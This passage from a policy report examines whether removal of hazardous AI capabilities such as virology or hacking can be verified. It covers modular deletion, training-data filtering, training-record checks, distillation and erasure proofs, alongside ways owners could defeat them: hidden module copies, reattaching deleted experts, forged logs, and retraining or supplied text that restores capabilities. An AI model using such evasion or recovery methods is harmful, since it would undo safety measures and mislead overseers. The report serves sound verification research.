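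Roland and colleagues tested a simple design alongside GRAM. They trained a core on general text, froze it, and then trained a small add-on called an adapter for each subject. With accurate labels, this design removed subjects about as well as GRAM, though the adapters interfered with one another when several were active. But even with a frozen core, hashes could not show that the general text contained no virology, because that would require checking the training itself.

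Modular designs also make the deletion easy to reverse. The arms treaties required cuts away from the assembly joints, but a removable module comes off at a joint. When Jin and colleagues put the deleted experts back into the cleaned-up Qwen3.5, its hazardous biology score rose from 32.4% to 80.8% with no further training.

A hidden copy of a module is also smaller than a hidden copy of the whole model. Each GRAM module in the 800-million-parameter model had about 49 million parameters, or roughly 100 megabytes. The owner could retrain the core so that the old module no longer worked with it, but that would change the core's hash, and a little more training might make the module work again.

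### What happens when the labels are wrong?

Every design that separates subjects needs a person or program to decide which text belongs to which subject. This is hard to do accurately for billions of documents. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant text, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

Gradient routing and its successors partly compensate for documents that the labelling missed. Once the virology module has learned from labelled text to predict virology, it also helps predict unlabelled virology text. That leaves less error to correct, so the core learns less from the unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

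Shilov and colleagues measured how much of a capability survives deletion when some of its training text is unlabelled. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories, planning to remove the Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on just under one million tokens of it. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all 144 million. The leak after deletion was smaller in larger models, but the largest they tested for this had only 64 million parameters.

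In one test, Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their data. GRAM then performed as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model given 60% of its training. Filtering and the frozen core with adapters both performed as well as an ordinary model given 85%.

The designs easiest to verify can be the most vulnerable to bad labels. If the core is trained and frozen before the virology module exists, it learns from every virology document the classifier missed, with no module yet to absorb any of it. GRAM is less vulnerable because the core and the modules learn together, but for the same reason a hash cannot show what the core learned.

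### Could the model rebuild the skill from general knowledge?

A model keeps some ability in a subject after the module for it is deleted. In a test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues' model did as well on one removed topic as an ordinary model had done after 61% of its training. A model that had never seen stories on that topic did slightly better, matching the ordinary model at 65% of its training. Most of that ability presumably came from general English, which every topic needs.

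Dangerous subjects overlap with useful ones in the same way. Cloud and colleagues note that knowledge of biology includes much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon, so a model might work out the rest from ordinary biology. A developer could put more biology in the removable module, but removing it would then take out more useful knowledge. With REX, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of a general knowledge test but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in score after biology was removed.

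A user can also supply the missing knowledge. Shilov and colleagues expect that their model, like one trained on filtered data, could still use dangerous information pasted into a prompt. A more generally capable model could probably do more with a few pages of instructions. So an agreement could not define removal only by which module was deleted.

### Would developers accept the cost?

The added computing cost looks bearable. Shilov and colleagues estimate the penalty at 5% to 6%, or $5 million to $6 million on a $100 million training run. Destroying a Pershing II cost about 2.5% of what the United States had spent on each missile. The Army paid that only once it had to destroy the missiles, but a developer pays for a removable module even if nobody ever asks for its removal.

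Training GRAM takes about as much computing as training one ordinary model, and its four modules allow 16 combinations of subjects. But Roland and colleagues warn that using the method in production would take significant effort and add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid. They also do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

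Developers have a commercial reason to be interested in GRAM and REX, because with either one a company could offer the full model to approved researchers and a reduced one to the public. Anthropic, which makes Claude, provided computing for the GRAM tests and employs two of the paper's authors. But a company that builds modules to offer both versions will want to keep the dangerous ones, and an agreement that required deleting every copy would remove much of the commercial benefit.

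Developers would also have to choose the removable subjects before training. The INF negotiators could write an elimination procedure for the SS-20 long after the Soviet Union had built it, but governments that became worried about a new capability in a finished model could use only methods like REX.

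## Could inspectors check the training or the deletion instead of the model?

Inspectors could learn more from watching an owner train or delete a model than from examining the finished weights, just as INF inspectors learned more from watching an SS-20 being destroyed than from examining its wreckage. They could check that the training text omits a subject, re-run parts of the training, or watch the owner train a clean replacement and erase the old model. Researchers have tried versions of these checks, mostly on small models and small devices. None of the checks would reveal a copy the owner kept elsewhere.

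### Leaving the subject out of the training text

If a model never learns a subject, its owner has nothing to suppress later. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering out text related to biological weapons before training. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". The stricter filter removed all flagged documents, which were 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. In the final phase, a milder filter kept flagged documents that a classifier rated harmless, which cut the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

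The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder of two tests of the removed subject, and their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer. They also withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text about that subject, more than ten times as much as models treated with the best suppression methods could withstand. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text restored none of the removed knowledge, although it quickly undid the suppression in other models.

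Filtering takes little computing to repeat. The whole run took about a day and a half on 80 AI chips, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. Inspectors could run the same filter on the declared text and compare the results. They could check a modular model's general training text the same way.

A filtered model can still use information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models answered well. Adding a suppression method prevented this, but no model withstood both retraining and a supplied passage together.

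The choice of questions can mislead an inspector. On the standard multiple-choice test for this subject, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone.

### Why did Moonshot's cut remove so little?

The Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar with hacking and got a much smaller effect. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material related to cyberattacks from part of the training. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained with that material left in solved 90.5% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth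 of the improvement.

One reason may be that Moonshot started removing security data late in the model's training. The Kimi announcement describes K3.1 Pro as a "post-trained version of Kimi K3", so it inherited whatever K3 had already learned. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot removed security data from two later stages: mid-training, which continues the original training on selected text, and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

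The subject being removed probably matters more. Moonshot kept its general coding tasks, and a model that can read a program and find its faults has much of what a hacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of the training documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Hacking is neither a precise fact nor a general tendency, but it draws on programming knowledge spread throughout the training data. An agreement requiring developers to filter out hacking material could therefore be easy to verify but have little effect.

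### Checking the training record

A filter is useful to inspectors only if the developer trained the model on the filtered text. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to check this kind of claim, in which the developer logs the data used at each training step and regularly saves the model's weights in files called checkpoints. A verifier can then pick two checkpoints, repeat the training between them and see whether the result matches the later one.

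Jia and colleagues designed the log mainly to settle disputes over who had trained a model. They argued that forging a log would take at least as much computing as the training itself. That would deter a thief looking for a shortcut, but a government hiding a weapons programme might be willing to use that much computing.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, adapted the idea to owners who can afford to cheat. Their method has three main parts:

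1. **Fix the order.** The owner hashes every document and combines the hashes into one number, which determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character in one document changes both.
2. **Look for recent memories.** A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. Inspectors check whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the documents the owner says it had just used.
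3. **Re-run suspicious parts.** If something looks wrong, inspectors repeat that stretch of training. The weights never match exactly, because the hardware introduces small errors, so they allow a small difference.

The first part is meant to prevent the forged batches that Thudi and colleagues described, because an owner who swaps a document also changes the order of all the others. If inspectors test 1% of the text, the new checks add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting the computation for re-running.

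Choi and colleagues tried four kinds of cheating on a language model with 124 million parameters.

| What the owner does | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Joins the records of two different training runs | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of the earlier text |
| Invents checkpoints to smooth over the jump | No memory of the text supposedly just used |
| Trains on extra text without reporting it | A larger change in the weights than usual, then re-running |
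| Reports text that it never used | Weaker memory of that text, then re-running |

Extra text is the most important case for an agreement on capabilities. The smallest addition Choi and colleagues tested was computer code equal to 5% of one of the 18 stretches between checkpoints, or about 0.3% of the whole run, and they detected it by re-running the training. The same share of O'Brien and colleagues' run would be about 1.5 billion tokens, five times as much text as their filtered models withstood in retraining. The comparison is rough because the models and subjects differ, but an owner might be able to teach a forbidden subject with less extra text than Choi and colleagues detected. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of extra text confined to a few stretches.

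Their method also does not cover reinforcement learning, because the data do not exist until training starts. This is a serious gap for recent models. According to Maier, Moonshot traced the rise in its model's hacking ability partly to security tasks in reinforcement learning.

Inspectors would need the owner's data, code and weights, and similar hardware. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust, which serves the same purpose as an information barrier for warheads. They also suggest that chips occasionally save a snapshot or hash of their memory for inspectors to compare with the record. They expect this to take one to five years to develop.

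Inspectors could not rely only on watching what enters a data centre, because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out, the owner could generate training text inside it. The paper suggests that chips could issue certificates recording the work they do, and lose some functions if nobody confirms receipt in time.

### Could mathematics replace the inspectors?

A cryptographic proof could let an owner show that it followed the declared training steps without revealing the data. Choi and colleagues rejected this approach in 2023 as too slow, but it has since become faster for some kinds of training.

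*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. Producing the proof took about 17 seconds per training step in the smaller of two set-ups and 31 seconds in the larger. Proving 10,000 steps one at a time would therefore take the owner about two days in the smaller set-up and three and a half in the larger. A laptop could then check a combined proof of all 10,000 steps in 0.13 seconds. Like the treaties' procedures, this makes checking very easy, although the owner has to do much more work.

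*zkLLMPoT* (2026) handles models about a hundred times larger than earlier proof-of-training systems could. It certifies the outcome of training with a single run of the model, so the time needed does not rise with the number of training steps. The drawback for arms control is that one run of a finished model presumably cannot rule out that the model was also trained on other data.

Inspectors could also detect training by monitoring the electric current that AI chips draw. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current flowing into a chip with a sensor outside it. Software that had learned the chip's current patterns while the chip was idle or answering questions flagged at least 99.9% of the periods in which it was training a model. The software did so even when the operator used one of five methods to disguise the training.

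This monitoring would not reveal what the model was learning, but it could support a ban on further training after a removal. It works only on chips that inspectors know about, and it needs a good recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recording, the software raised an alarm during almost all of them.

### Training a clean successor

An owner who already has a model with the capability could train a replacement by distillation, in which a new model (the student) is trained to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). Companies often use distillation to make smaller and cheaper models.

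Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first showed why the student's starting point matters. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then adjusted the bilingual model until its outputs matched the English-only model's almost perfectly, even on Korean text. When they retrained the adjusted model on Korean, it still learned much faster than the English-only model did. A student that started from random weights and imitated the same English-only model had no such advantage.

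Two models can therefore give almost the same answers even though one of them would relearn the removed material faster. An inspector who knew which model had started from random weights would have useful evidence that questioning the models could not provide.

In practice, an owner would not have a perfect teacher. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model, then trained a student from random weights to imitate the unlearned model. The student relearned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned model did, and in some tests almost as slowly as a model that had never been trained on Korean.

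They also tried a cheaper version that damages the old weights instead of discarding them, then repairs the model by distillation. Each new weight is

(1 − *α*) × old weight + *α* × *β* × random noise

where *α* sets how much of the old weight to discard and *β* sets the size of the noise. With *α* = 0.6, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus a little noise. Raising *α* made relearning slower but the repair more expensive. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered text. It used 60% to 80% of the computing and needed labels for only 0.01% of the text.

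Lee and colleagues got weaker results when they tried to remove hazardous biology and hacking knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter Google model. The model relearned the knowledge more slowly, but its general knowledge score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers think they used too little text to repair the model, only 0.015% as much as in its original training data.

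A full restart would be easier to inspect than a partial one. Inspectors could supply the random starting weights themselves, so the student could learn only from the text and the teacher's outputs. They would not need the teacher's training history, but they would still have to test the student, because a teacher that kept some of the capability could pass it on. In the arithmetic tests, students resisted relearning less well when their teachers' unlearning had been less successful.

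### Proving that the old weights are gone

Training a clean successor achieves little if the owner keeps the old model. Perito and Tsudik's *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010) describes how a small device, such as a wireless sensor, could prove that it had overwritten its memory. The aim was to clear malicious software from such devices.

The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its whole memory, and the device sends the data back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that kept even a small hidden file would not have room for all of it. To save time, the device can instead return a short checksum of the data. The checksum depends on a key that arrives after the data, so the device cannot calculate it as the data comes in and then discard the data. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about a minute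 and calculating the checksum took another 28 to 95 seconds.

Larger storage would take longer to fill, but 100 terabytes would still take only about 28 hours at one gigabyte per second. Checking a sample of the storage, as Perito and Tsudik suggest for sensors, would be faster but would work poorly for AI models. A 16-gigabyte model takes up 0.016% of 100 terabytes, so a check of 512 random blocks would miss it about 92% of the time.

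The proof depends on the inspectors knowing how much memory the device has, on nobody having altered the hardware, and on the device answering without help. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) notes that such protocols are "trivially defeated" if another device can do the work. It presents versions that allow outside help as long as the connection to the helper is slow. Data centres have very fast connections, so inspectors would probably have to disconnect the machines from the network.

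*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compared seven protocols on three small devices and found them practical, although slow devices needed several seconds. Some protocols guarantee the erasure of only part of the memory, in one example 90% of eight kilobytes. A 90% guarantee for 100 terabytes would leave ten terabytes unaccounted for, enough for more than 600 copies of a 16-gigabyte model.

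Gil-Pons and colleagues also distinguish these protocols from permanent destruction, which has to prevent a laboratory from recovering the old data. An owner who did not need to reuse the drives could shred them in front of inspectors, much as crews crushed missile casings.

But neither shredding nor a proof of erasure provides any evidence about copies on other machines.

### A testing period after removal

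An AI agreement could set a fixed period for outside testers to try to recover the removed capability, loosely like START I's visibility period for bombers. This idea comes from the comparison with the treaty, and neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues propose it.

Such a period would make more sense if the agreement set the amount of work as well as the number of days. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' long retraining attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour. They took their material from biology, chemistry and hacking datasets and tests, which they cite as costing more than $200,000 to create. Testers would therefore need good data more than time.

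More attempts would also help less than more satellite passes, because ten teams using the same method may all fail for the same reason, while clouds that hide a bomber one week may be gone the next. The agreement could require several different methods, including retraining combined with supplied text, which got past every defence O'Brien and colleagues tried. Testers could also retrain a similar model that had never learned the subject, to see how quickly it learned.

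The testers would have to work in a secure place, because each successful test would recreate the capability. Inspectors could record the model's hash at the start and check it again before the owner put the model into use. The owner would probably want to keep the old weights until the new model had passed, so erasing them would have to come last.

A model that passed might still fail later if researchers found a better method. Testers could re-examine a model that stayed on its owner's computers, but as Constantin notes, nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. For such models, testing would have to finish before release. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November, which left at most 12 days. Outsiders could use the model through Moonshot's services during that time, but without the weights they could not run their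 own retraining tests.
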